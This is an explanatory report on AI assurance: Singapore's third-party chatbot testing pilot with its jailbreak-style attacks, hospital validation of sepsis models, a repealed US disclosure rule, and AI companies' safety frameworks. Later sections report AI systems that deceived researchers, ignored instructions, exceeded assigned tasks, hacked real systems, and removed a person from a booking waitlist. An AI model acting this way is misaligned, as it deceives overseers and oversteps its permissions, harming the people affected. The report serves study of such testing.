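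1. Risks: Fourtitude named three risks. The chatbot might offend racial, cultural or religious groups, give inaccurate answers, or be unfriendly and hard to use. The company worried that a model trained overseas wouldn't know Malaysian laws and customs, and the test covered only the risk of causing offence.
2. Prompts: Fourtitude supplied 68 prompts on 34 sensitive topics, of which 11 were racial, 10 religious, 9 cultural and 4 about general safety.
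3. Attacks: AIDX's software applied ten methods of getting round the chatbot's safeguards to each prompt, which produced 680 more.
4. Scoring: the software compared each answer with a preset definition of unsafe behaviour and calculated the share of attacks that succeeded. Human experts reviewed only high-risk answers with low safety scores.
5. Report: AIDX discussed the first results with Fourtitude, ran extra tests and wrote a report. The work took about three weeks, but the first round of tests took only a day.

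AIDX also ran the same prompts on the underlying model without the rest of the chatbot, because an attack success rate means little without a baseline. As a hypothetical example, if 34 of the 680 attacks had worked on the chatbot (5%) and 136 had worked on the model alone (20%), the filter and other added parts would have stopped three quarters of the attacks that worked on the model alone. The foundation published only a "disguised" version of the actual results, and AIDX undertook to delete the test data afterwards, so outsiders can't check how well the chatbot did.

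The scoring method can miss offensive answers because experts read only the answers that the automatic grader flags. For example, if 20 of 1,000 answers are offensive, and the grader catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones, it flags 16 + 49 = 65 answers. Experts can clear the 49 harmless ones, but they never see the four offensive answers that the grader missed. To find those, they would have to read a sample of the answers marked as safe.

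AIDX also had trouble deciding what counted as a successful defence. A chatbot that refuses every question about religion won't insult any religion, but it also can't tell a customer whether an office closes for Hari Raya.

Fourtitude's own prompts made the test more relevant, and AIDX would probably have struggled to write equally good ones without local knowledge. But a company may overlook the same dangers when writing test prompts as when designing its product.

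### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

Fourtitude and AIDX were one of the pairs in a trial that IMDA and the foundation launched in February 2025. The trial brought together 17 deployers and 16 testing firms, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), published that May. About half of the 33 organisations were in Singapore, and the rest were in eight other places, including Britain, Germany and the United States. The rules required every application to be in use or intended for use, and its tester to come from outside the company that built or deployed it.

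The 17 applications came from ten industries, including banking, insurance and healthcare. One summarised medical reports, another drafted emails to a bank's wealthy clients, and a third helped investigate money laundering. A person checked or acted on the output in 12 of them, and only three used AI agents.

Deployers worried most about inaccurate or incomplete answers, followed by breaches of existing regulations and unsafe content, and they chose measures to match these concerns. For a tool that screens job candidates, the tester used impact ratios by sex and race, the same measure as in New York's compulsory audits. Changi Airport's chatbot had two testers. One tried to provoke harmful answers, and the other simulated ordinary travellers with unusual questions. The airport also wanted to know how often the chatbot refused questions it should have answered.

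Many of the tests took the deployer and tester a total of 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, though a few took hundreds of hours.

#### Test data and rare failures

Deployers seldom had suitable test data, a difficulty that 13 of the 17 projects reported. Ready-made benchmarks could test a chatbot for toxic language, but not for whether it quoted the company's refund policy correctly. Changi General Hospital had old patient records, but someone had to label them before software could use them in a test.

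Most testers used a few hundred test cases, which is too few to find rare faults. Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, writes in the pilot's report that catching a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. IMDA repeats the figure in its guide, but it is much too low. If a fault affects a share *p* of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent prompts is

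1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a fault appears in one of every 10,000 answers, a test with 10,000 prompts has only a 63% chance of revealing it. Raising that chance to 99.99% takes about 92,000 prompts, while 300 prompts would reveal the fault only 3% of the time. A chatbot that answers 10,000 questions a day would make this mistake about once a day, and a typical test in the pilot would probably have missed it.

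In red teaming, testers aim at likely weak points instead of sampling at random, which improves their odds of finding failures. But the share of attacks that succeed is then a poor measure of how often ordinary users will get a bad answer.

#### Testing the application and not just the model

Developers of language models test them before release, but a deployer adds documents, filters and instructions, any of which can fail. The hospital's application extracted key facts from medical reports and recommended how to monitor each patient. Softserve, the tester, compared the application's final output with a doctor's. It also checked the extracted facts against a correct list, and applied the standard medical guideline to those facts to see whether the guideline led to the same recommendation as the application.

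These additional tests can show where an error began. If the facts are right but the recommendation is wrong, the hospital knows which part to repair. The tests can also expose a correct answer that the application reached by luck, and they needed only simple scripts. A grader that scores a summary's overall quality, by contrast, may treat all the facts as equally important, so a summary of a colonoscopy report could score well even with the wrong number of polyps.

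#### AI models as graders

Human experts are more reliable graders, but they are too slow and expensive to read thousands of answers, so most testers had a second language model grade them. The foundation's report gives the number of applications as 14 in one place and 13 in another.

IMDA warns that grading models may score the same answer differently from one run to the next, and may give longer answers higher scores. Most testers in the pilot therefore compared the models' scores with the judgments of human experts. This is sensible, but it shifts much of the work back to the experts. The foundation found that companies underestimated how much of the experts' time testing would take.

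### What the pilot leaves open

The pilot shows that an outside firm can test a working AI product within weeks, at a cost most large companies could afford. It provides less evidence that the tests found faults, because IMDA and the foundation "sought no access" to the results. This probably made companies more willing to take part, but it also means the organisers can't say how many applications failed or how many their owners fixed.

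An earlier exercise on models gives better evidence that such testing finds faults. In late 2024, IMDA and partners in nine Asian countries had experts in language and culture question several language models. The experts found that cultural bias was not uncommon even in everyday use, and that gender bias was the most frequent kind. The exercise didn't test whether the models' developers then fixed the problems they found.

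The companies in the pilot volunteered, so they were probably more careful than most, and some chose their own testers. Several are banks and hospitals that would have done some testing anyway, so without a comparison group, even a list of repairs would not show what the pilot added. The pilot also cannot show whether companies will pay for outside tests without a government programme to arrange them, or whether the tests reduce harm.

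The organisers also have an interest in the outcome. At the launch, IMDA said the pilot would help grow the market for third-party testing. Testing firms wrote several guest articles in the report, which advises companies to draw on the experience of specialist testers. The advice may well be right, but the organisers were unlikely to conclude that third-party testing was unnecessary when they had designed the pilot partly to build that industry.

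IMDA gives one example of changed behaviour, from a different programme. CREX, a startup whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions, did not know where to begin with AI risks. With guidance from IMDA and the consultancy Deloitte, it identified invented emissions figures as its main risk, and it now assesses risks and runs tests as a regular part of development. AI Verify is meant to bring about this sort of change, although the account comes from IMDA, which helped CREX make the change.

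The foundation could easily collect more such evidence, because its web form for companies that have used AI Verify already includes a question about what actions they took afterwards. Publishing a count of the answers, including those from companies that changed nothing, would be more informative than another set of case studies.

### The sandbox and accredited testers

The foundation and IMDA made the pilot a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, the AI Verify Foundation (2026) reported. The latest 13 applications included a chatbot that offers emotional support to children and an AI agent that helps with hiring.

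The 30 applications probably include the pilot's 17, since 17 + 13 = 30. If so, the sandbox tested fewer in its first ten months than the pilot did in about four months. Companies may be less eager to volunteer now, or the newer tests may take longer.

Three of the 13 deployers had also been in the pilot, which suggests that they found it useful, though some may have valued the publicity. One of the three, Fourtitude, worked with a different tester, Dynamo AI, to check a customer service chatbot for invented answers, data leaks, and offensive remarks about race, religion, politics and royalty. This test was much broader than Fourtitude's first, which had left accuracy out. According to the AI Verify Foundation (2025), one lesson was that a company can't simply copy safeguards from one setting to another.

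IMDA's guide, which draws on the pilot, covers five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to attack. To test for bias, a tester can change only an applicant's sex and see whether the recommendation changes. IMDA lets each organisation set its own pass mark, because a medical application needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry service. That is reasonable, but a careless deployer could choose a mark its product already meets.

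In October 2026 IMDA released a similar guide for AI agents. The guide tells testers to examine an agent's actions throughout a task as well as the final result, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). An agent in Australia that was supposed to book a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list, as Chee reported in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (2026). A tester who checked only whether the user got closer to a place in the class might have counted this as a success.

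On the same day, IMDA named the first five firms that the foundation had accredited as testers: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Under its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the AI Verify Foundation checks a firm's technical skills, finances and business activity in Singapore, charges no fee, and gives accreditation for 12 months. New York, by contrast, doesn't vet its auditors. The foundation says that accreditation does not guarantee the safety of the systems a firm tests.

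All five firms, or their parent companies, had been testers in the pilot. This is partly to be expected, because few firms do this work and the pilot gave them a track record. But Resaro is also one of the foundation's premier members, along with companies such as Google and Microsoft. The foundation's judgments of testers would be more convincing if it published its assessments.

### Certification under ISO/IEC 42001

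A company that wants outside approval can also seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. An auditor examines how the company manages its AI work. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) matches the standard to AI Verify under headings that include an AI policy, staff responsibilities, ways to report concerns, and a process for assessing a system's impact. These are much closer to AI Verify's process checks than to AIDX's 680 attacks.

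| | Test by an outside firm | ISO/IEC 42001 certification |
|---|---|---|
| What the examiner studies | One application's behaviour | The organisation's policies and procedures |
| A typical finding about a chatbot | It insulted a religion in 12 of 680 attacks | A named manager handles complaints about offensive answers |
| What may go wrong afterwards | An update changes the chatbot's behaviour | Staff follow the procedure and still miss the fault |

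Testing and good management processes can complement each other. A test reveals faults present on the day it is run, and a good management process makes it more likely that someone will repeat the test after an update. An auditor may also check that the company has a testing procedure, but customers can't learn from the certificate how the chatbot performed.

It is unclear whether certified companies act differently. Cedars Digital (2026), a Singaporean company that makes carbon accounting software, announced its certification in June. One of its executives called the certificate a promise that the company governs its AI properly. SGS, which issued the certificate, said it demonstrated a governance framework in line with international standards. Neither mentioned a product that the company had changed, delayed or dropped because of the process. Even if certified companies had fewer AI failures,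 the certificate might not be the reason, because companies that already have good procedures can get it most easily.

In April 2026 Singapore proposed a standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which would cover methods for benchmarking and red teaming, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). During the pilot, Yifan Jia of AIDX had asked for common standards so that results from different testers would be comparable. An agency choosing between two chatbots could then ask both vendors for results from the same test.

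## Hospital checks on predictive tools before and after use

An outside firm tested Changi General Hospital's application as part of Singapore's pilot. American hospitals generally have to arrange any tests of their predictive tools themselves. These tools estimate, for example, which inpatients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or which patients will soon be readmitted after going home. The developer may report its own test results in a model card, but those results come from other hospitals' patients. In local validation, the hospital tests the tool on its own patients and records before relying on it.

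### Why results from elsewhere may not hold

A hospital's patients may be older, poorer or sicker than those in the developer's data, and its staff may keep records differently. If nurses in one hospital enter vital signs every hour and nurses in another enter them at the end of a shift, the same tool will raise the alarm hours later in the second hospital. A tool's scores can also depend on how doctors treat patients. If the tool uses medication records, it may give a patient a high score only because a doctor has already ordered antibiotics, and the doctor then learns nothing new from the alert.

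Even a tool with the same error rates everywhere can be much less useful in one hospital than in another. Suppose that a sepsis tool catches 80% of patients with sepsis and wrongly flags 10% of the others:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with sepsis | 50 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 40 | 16 |
| False alerts | 95 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 40 ÷ 135 = 30% | 16 ÷ 114 = 14% |
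| Patients examined for each case found | 3.4 | 7.1 |

The share of alerts that are correct, called the positive predictive value, is half as high in hospital B because sepsis is rarer there. Doctors who examine seven patients to find one case may start to ignore the alerts, and the tool will then help them catch far fewer than 80% of cases.

*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* tested existing readmission models on data from real patients in Maryland and Florida. The CMS model performed poorly in both states before it was retrained. Retraining it on local data made it more accurate and reduced bias between groups of patients. Results varied a lot between hospitals, so findings from a whole state's patients might not hold at a single hospital.

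### Epic's sepsis model

Epic sells the most widely used electronic health record system in the United States, and many of its customers use its sepsis model. The first version was a formula with fixed weights, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so the same readings produced the same score in every hospital.

The sepsis model was already in wide use when outside researchers published the best-known test of it in 2021. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's area under the curve (AUC) ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. The model was slightly worse than chance in one test and fairly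 good in another, and a hospital could not know how well it would perform there without testing it.

In November 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital trains on its own data. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, a newer international definition of sepsis. The timing suggests that the critical tests contributed to the redesign, although companies also replace old models for commercial reasons. If they did, the tests helped change a product that hundreds of hospitals use, and most of the instruments in the earlier cases have not been shown to have that much effect.

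*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the new version on 227,091 hospital stays in four large American health systems and found an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. This looks much better than the old range, but the two aren't strictly comparable because the hospitals were different and the definition of sepsis may have been too. The study also found wide variation between institutions, a low positive predictive value and a heavy load of alerts.

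A model can have a high AUC even when few of its alerts are correct. The AUC doesn't depend on how rare sepsis is, so hospitals A and B in the example above could have the same AUC. The study recommends that hospitals validate the model locally, plan how staff will deal with false alerts and find ways to silence some of them. Even a model trained on local data evidently still needs to be tested there.

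The result also depends on what the tester counts. A sepsis model produces new scores throughout a patient's stay, but many studies use only each patient's highest score. If the model wrongly flags one patient ten times, a study that counts patients records one false alarm, even though the nurse was interrupted ten times. A hospital that wants to know how much work the tool will cause should count the alerts.

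### From request to withdrawal

A full hospital procedure has six steps:

1. Request: a department explains what problem the tool should solve, who will see its output and what they will do about it.
2. Committee review: doctors, nurses, data specialists and managers examine the developer's evidence and decide whether the tool deserves a trial.
3. Silent trial: the tool produces scores from the hospital's own data, but staff who treat patients don't see them. Reviewers compare the scores with what actually happened.
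4. Limited launch: one or two wards use the tool, and the hospital checks whether staff respond to it and how much work it causes.
5. Monitoring: the hospital keeps measuring accuracy and alerts, and repeats the tests after an update or a change in how staff keep records.
6. Withdrawal: the hospital switches the tool off if its results fall below a level that the committee set in advance.

UW Health, a health system in Wisconsin, describes its version of the committee in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*. The committee oversees tools that affect clinical care, including those that help allocate resources, such as forecasts of how long patients will stay. It does not oversee models with no clear link to care, such as one that predicts whether a patient will pay. It may exempt a medical device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has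 approved if UW Health cannot modify the device's model and its performance is well established.

The committee's principles require every model, whether from a vendor or developed in-house, to be validated on UW Health's own data. Clinicians also review its output. Besides the usual error rates, the committee considers the number of alarms, the number of patients examined for each case found, fairness, cost-effectiveness and the effect on patients' health. It wants each prediction tied to an action where possible, because a risk score can help patients only if someone acts on it.

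*Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical Decision Support* describes a silent test at UW Health of a tool that reads patients' records and flags possible opioid misuse. Before launch, a physician and an informatics expert reviewed a sample of 100 hospital stays from 2021. The tool caught 93% of true cases (its sensitivity) and correctly did not flag 92% of other patients (its specificity). These figures were similar to earlier published ones. Several hospital committees then approved the tool, including those for inpatient operations and decision support.

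The 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity ran from 66% to 99%, about what one would get from catching 13 of 14 cases, so this test could not rule out that the tool misses a third of cases. The reviewers also deliberately included extra patients with diagnoses related to substance use. That was sensible because a random sample of 100 might have contained only two or three cases, but it made the alerts look more reliable than they would be on an ordinary ward. If 3% of ordinary patients misused opioids, only about 26% of alerts would be correct at the same error rates.

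#### Testing for bias

The University of California's health system in Davis uses a model to predict which patients are likely to need emergency or unplanned hospital care in the next 12 months and so might benefit from a care manager. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* compared the model's predictions with what happened over the following year to patients of different races, genders and neighbourhoods.

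Comparing predicted with actual admissions in each group can reveal that a model underestimates one group's needs. Suppose the model predicts 200 admissions in each of two groups of 1,000 patients, but the first group has 200 and the second has 300. The model has underestimated the second group's admissions by a third, so too few of its members will get a care manager. The hospital could then correct the scores or lower the cut-off for that group, if the law allows it.

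Small hospitals may have too few patients to run this test, even if they have the money. If a tool catches 24 of a hospital's 30 sepsis cases in a year, its sensitivity is 80%, with a confidence interval from about 61% to 92%. If six of the 30 patients belong to a minority group, one more missed case would lower the tool's sensitivity for that group from 83% to 67%. Hospitals could pool their data to get more precise estimates, but pooling can hide local differences, as it does in New York's bias audits.

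#### Monitoring a tool that people act on

Monitoring a tool in use is harder than running a silent trial because staff respond to its alerts. If an alert leads a doctor to treat an infection early and the patient never develops sepsis, the records will show a false alarm. A successful tool can therefore appear to get worse. A hospital can partly avoid this by withholding a few alerts at random and comparing those patients with patients whose alerts were shown, but many doctors would object, with some justification.

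Records of how often people overrule a tool are easier to collect. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older Americans, is trying out AI in six states to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians had reviewed them. They therefore approved

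(84 − 62) ÷ (100 − 62) = 58%

of the requests that the AI had not. This isn't necessarily an error rate of 58%, because the tool may be supposed to pass doubtful requests to a person. But without the record, nobody could investigate. The public learned of it only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the documents.

### How many hospitals test their tools

The best-known national figures come from a 2025 *Health Affairs* study by Paige Nong and colleagues. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* reports that the study found 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested them for bias. That is about 40% and 29% of all US hospitals.

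Of the hospitals that used the models, 92% used them to predict how inpatients' health would develop, and 79% had models from the company that supplied their health records, according to MedTech Dive. Hospitals that built their own models already had the data and staff to test them, and were more likely to do so, but bought models probably need local tests more.

Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals with higher profit margins and those that belonged to a larger health system were more likely to test their models locally. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health, where Nong works, describes a growing digital divide between well-funded hospitals and the rest. A poor hospital may therefore be less able to find out that a tool it bought doesn't suit its patients.

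ONC, the federal office for health information technology, reports that most hospitals tested predictive AI for accuracy and bias in 2024 and monitored it after launch. This suggests that testing for bias has risen from the earlier 44%, unless the questions changed. The results also depend a good deal on how researchers count hospitals that test. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, which asked about testing in 2024, counted a hospital as doing a given kind of test only if the test covered most or all of its predictive tools, so a hospital that tested two tools out of ten would not count.

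*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), the most recent survey, analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals in 2025. It found that 81% used some kind of AI and 77% used generative AI, mostly to write up conversations between doctors and patients. The paper gives two figures for predictive AI use, 69% in its table and 66% in its text.

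Richwine and colleagues also found that 57% of hospitals had predictive AI built into their health records, whereas ONC's figure for 2024 was 71%. The difference seems more likely to come from a change in the questions or in who answered than from hospitals switching off so many tools in a year. That is a reason not to read much into small changes in any of these percentages.

After allowing for other differences, hospitals in a larger system were 24 percentage points more likely than independent ones to use predictive AI, and 43 points more likely to develop their own. Hospitals in the most deprived areas were 6 points less likely to use predictive AI, so they are less exposed to both its possible harms and its possible benefits.

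In these surveys, hospitals report whether they test their tools. The person answering is usually the one who knows most about the hospital's technology and has little reason to play down its efforts. The surveys don't show whether a bad result ever stopped a launch. Counts of the tools that hospital committees approve, change and reject are hard to find, at UW Health or elsewhere. In general, there is much better evidence that local tests find faults than that hospitals act on them or that patients benefit. A hospital could help show whether it acts on faults by publishing each tool's silent-trial results next to the committee's decision.

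### The federal disclosure rule

A committee that reviews a tool needs to know how the developer built and tested it. Since January 2025, developers of certified health record software have had to give users this information for the predictive tools the developers supply. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. In 2021, 96% of hospitals had it.

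The rule lists 31 "source attributes". They include much of the same information as a model card, along with who funded the tool and how the developer will maintain and monitor it. The California Attorney General (2026) compared them to a nutrition label. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks and keep the information up to date.

For the sepsis model, such a label could have prompted a hospital to ask whether the developer's test patients resembled its own, but it couldn't have shown how well the model would work there.

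#### The case for withdrawing it

In December 2025 HHS, the federal health department, proposed to remove the disclosure and risk management requirements. It gave several reasons:

- Developers had reported that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information while treating patients.
- HHS had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one of the attributes.
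- It also had no public evidence that disclosure had led any hospital to remove a poor algorithm or test one on local data.
- When it made the rule, HHS had forecast savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis detection alone, and it now believed that such benefits were not appearing.
- Many technology companies sell similar tools without certification, so the rule did not bind them.

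The last reason is a fair complaint. Extending the rule would also have solved the problem, but HHS says it lacks the authority to treat all such products alike. The forecast was probably also too optimistic, because no money would be saved until a hospital had read the label, chosen a better sepsis tool as a result and treated patients sooner.

The lack of public evidence is a weaker argument. Hospitals don't publish lists of the screens their staff open, so there would be little public evidence even if every committee used the source attributes. HHS also published its proposal less than a year after the information became available, which left little time to study its effects. HHS could have asked developers how often users opened the source attributes, which would have nearly settled whether anyone looked at them. The same proposal cites developers' usage figures for another feature, including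 66 million medication entries that Epic's customers had reconciled with patients' outside records.

Clinicians may also not be the main readers. According to Nonalgorithmic, most public comments opposed the removal, and some said the main readers were the hospital teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety. A doctor doesn't need to know how a company validated its sepsis model if a committee checked this before the hospital bought it. But supporters of the rule have not produced usage figures either, so it is unclear how many committees made such checks.

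#### What happens after 28 December 2026

ONC finalised the removal of the disclosures in October 2026, even though it scaled back the wider proposal. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the final version cuts 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven, whereas the proposal would have cut 34. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that developers will no longer have to review their risk management or update the attributes. The $1.55 billion is the estimated saving from the whole package, so it doesn't show what the disclosures cost.

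The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Until then, developers must provide the information. ONC argues that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules, but *Nonalgorithmic* notes that many tools inside health records fall outside FDA review.

Hospitals can still ask for the same 31 items in their purchase contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask for them again whenever the developer updates a model. A large health system can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and is less likely to have enough staff or patients to test the tool on its own.

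## Safety frameworks and public pledges of the leading AI companies

The leading AI companies have published rules for their own models, called safety frameworks. These are similar to a hospital committee's rule for how badly a sepsis tool must perform before staff switch it off, but they cover dangers that a customer could hardly test for, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Each company writes its own rules and judges whether its models pass. It gives up sales if a model fails, whereas a hospital loses little by rejecting a vendor's product.

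### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

Anthropic published one of the first frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and other leading companies followed. As *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains, the core idea is to test models for dangerous abilities and hold back any that are too risky until the company has reduced the risk. The steps are roughly these:

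1. Ability: the company names something a model must not do unguarded, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or copying itself onto other computers.
2. Threshold: it decides how much of that ability calls for stronger safeguards.
3. Test: its staff, sometimes with outside experts, measure how close a new model comes.
4. Safeguards: if the model is too close, the company adds protection against misuse and theft.
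5. Release: the model goes on sale only when those safeguards are in place.

Suppose a company decides that a model needs stronger safeguards if it triples novices' scores on a test of planning how to produce a dangerous virus. Novices with only the internet score 20% on average, and novices who can also use the model score 50%, so the model multiplies their scores by

50% ÷ 20% = 2.5.

That is below three, but with a dozen people in each group the true figure could easily be higher. The company therefore needs a rule for doubtful cases. If it adds safeguards only after proving that a model has crossed the threshold, this model goes on sale without them. Anthropic's policy required safeguards unless the company could show that a model was well below the threshold, so this model would get them. Canadian departments, by contrast, have to pick the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the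 answer to a question about risk.

### Claude Opus 4 and the stricter safeguards

Until May 2025 Anthropic released all its models under what it calls AI Safety Level 2. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, this meant training models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and defending the weights against opportunistic thieves. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. Level 3 protections have to withstand more sophisticated attackers, though not governments.

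Anthropic started to build the Level 3 measures before it had a model that needed them. It expected that one of the next models after Claude Sonnet 3.7, its latest at the time, might need them, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The measures included software that screens conversations for help with such weapons, and limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model weights.

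TIME magazine reported that safety evaluators then found that Claude Opus 4 might be able to help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed Level 3, but its policy required the higher level because of that uncertainty. It therefore released Opus 4 under Level 3 and a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under Level 2.

Anthropic's policy can explain why only one of these two models got the stronger safeguards. Pressure from laws, competitors and newspapers can't, because Anthropic released both models at the same time and faced the same pressures with each. A careful company without a written policy might also have protected its more dangerous model better, but it would have been less likely to have the safeguards ready.

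Because the safeguards were ready, Anthropic could follow its policy and still go ahead with the launch. The decision therefore provides little evidence of what the company would do if a model crossed a threshold and the safeguards were a year away.

It is harder to say whether the safeguards have prevented any harm. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply to a critic in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. If he is right, this would be evidence of reduced harm, the highest level of evidence, which hardly any other instrument can offer. But outsiders can't read the conversations to check, and some of the people Anthropic blocked may have been students or novelists.

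### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Reuters, Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

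OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond the tasks they had given it. These faults would matter most when a model works without human help, which Astra was supposed to do much better than its predecessor.

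Microsoft lost one customer when it refused to sell facial recognition to a police department. OpenAI gave up the launch of a flagship product in a month when its competitors were also releasing models, which makes its decision the clearest case so far of a developer dropping an AI product because of a safety test. The loss was still limited, because OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, at most about six weeks after customers could have expected the one it dropped.

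It is less clear that a written safety rule was the reason. A model that lies to its users and opens apps without permission is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and OpenAI might have held it back for commercial reasons alone. It would help to compare its scores with those of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released earlier in September, on the same tests. If Astra scored about as badly, the company's standards or circumstances must have changed in between.

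### Incidents, lawsuits and investors

Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, OpenAI now faces a class-action lawsuit over the hack, and The New York Times reported that the company had ignored staff concerns about security months before it. Executives had wanted faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. OpenAI evidently does not follow its safety staff's advice consistently, since at another time it shelved a model on their recommendation.

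OpenAI also announced its decision the day before its chief executive and others met President Trump at the White House to sign a safety accord. The timing may be a coincidence, but the meeting gave OpenAI an extra reason to look careful.

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for these tests, and a mistake in an outside firm's test environment gave the models access to the internet. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online during a test.

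By the end of August Anthropic had changed some of its security and alignment practices, apparently because of the incidents. It blamed the incidents on poor operational security and on two faults in the models, which could reason their way to a convenient conclusion and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards, but those disclosures seem not to have led to the same changes and were not enough to prevent the incidents.

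They also exposed a gap in the idea behind safety frameworks. A rule about which safeguards a company needs before releasing a model gives little protection during testing, when testers often have to remove the safeguards to find out what the model can do.

Money is another possible motive. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and its prospectus warns investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company facing that risk might improve its safeguards even if it had never published a framework. Financial motives can't easily explain why Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 under different levels, but most other safety decisions have several plausible causes, and even the companies may not know which one mattered.

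### How companies have loosened their frameworks

A framework restrains a company only as long as the company doesn't weaken it. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety, criticised Anthropic in October 2026 for two changes in particular. Version 3 of its policy dropped the commitment that, if Anthropic can't give enough assurance that the risks are under control, it will slow down or stop regardless of what its competitors do. Anthropic had also written a second, weaker document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which Calvin says has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally.

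Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including strict filters on biology and a delay to its Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were costly, but suspects that in several cases other considerations left the company little choice.

Anthropic wrote the second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with a California law it had supported. Since January 2026, the law has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company's lawyers have good reason to keep ambitious promises out of a document that a court can enforce, so making a pledge legally binding can lead the company to promise less.

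OpenAI had already loosened its framework in April 2025, when it added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as it says so publicly. Such loosening seems to be common. The news site Forkast reports that the expert panel behind a safety index found that leading companies had weakened or cancelled earlier commitments to pause near dangerous thresholds. Panel members complained of "moving goalposts". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a D+ on the index for their controls against catastrophic misuse.

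Companies have a serious argument for dropping a promise to stop even if their competitors don't. If one company stops and four others carry on, dangerous models will appear nearly as soon as they would have anyway, and the company that cared most about safety will have no customers and less influence. Amodei makes a version of this argument when he says Anthropic can raise the industry's standards much more effectively from the frontier.

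But each of the five companies can reason this way, and then none of them stops, even if all five would prefer a pause. The argument supports replacing the promise with a conditional one, such as a promise to stop if the others do, but not dropping it altogether. It also assumes that customers and regulators copy the leading company's caution rather than its speed.

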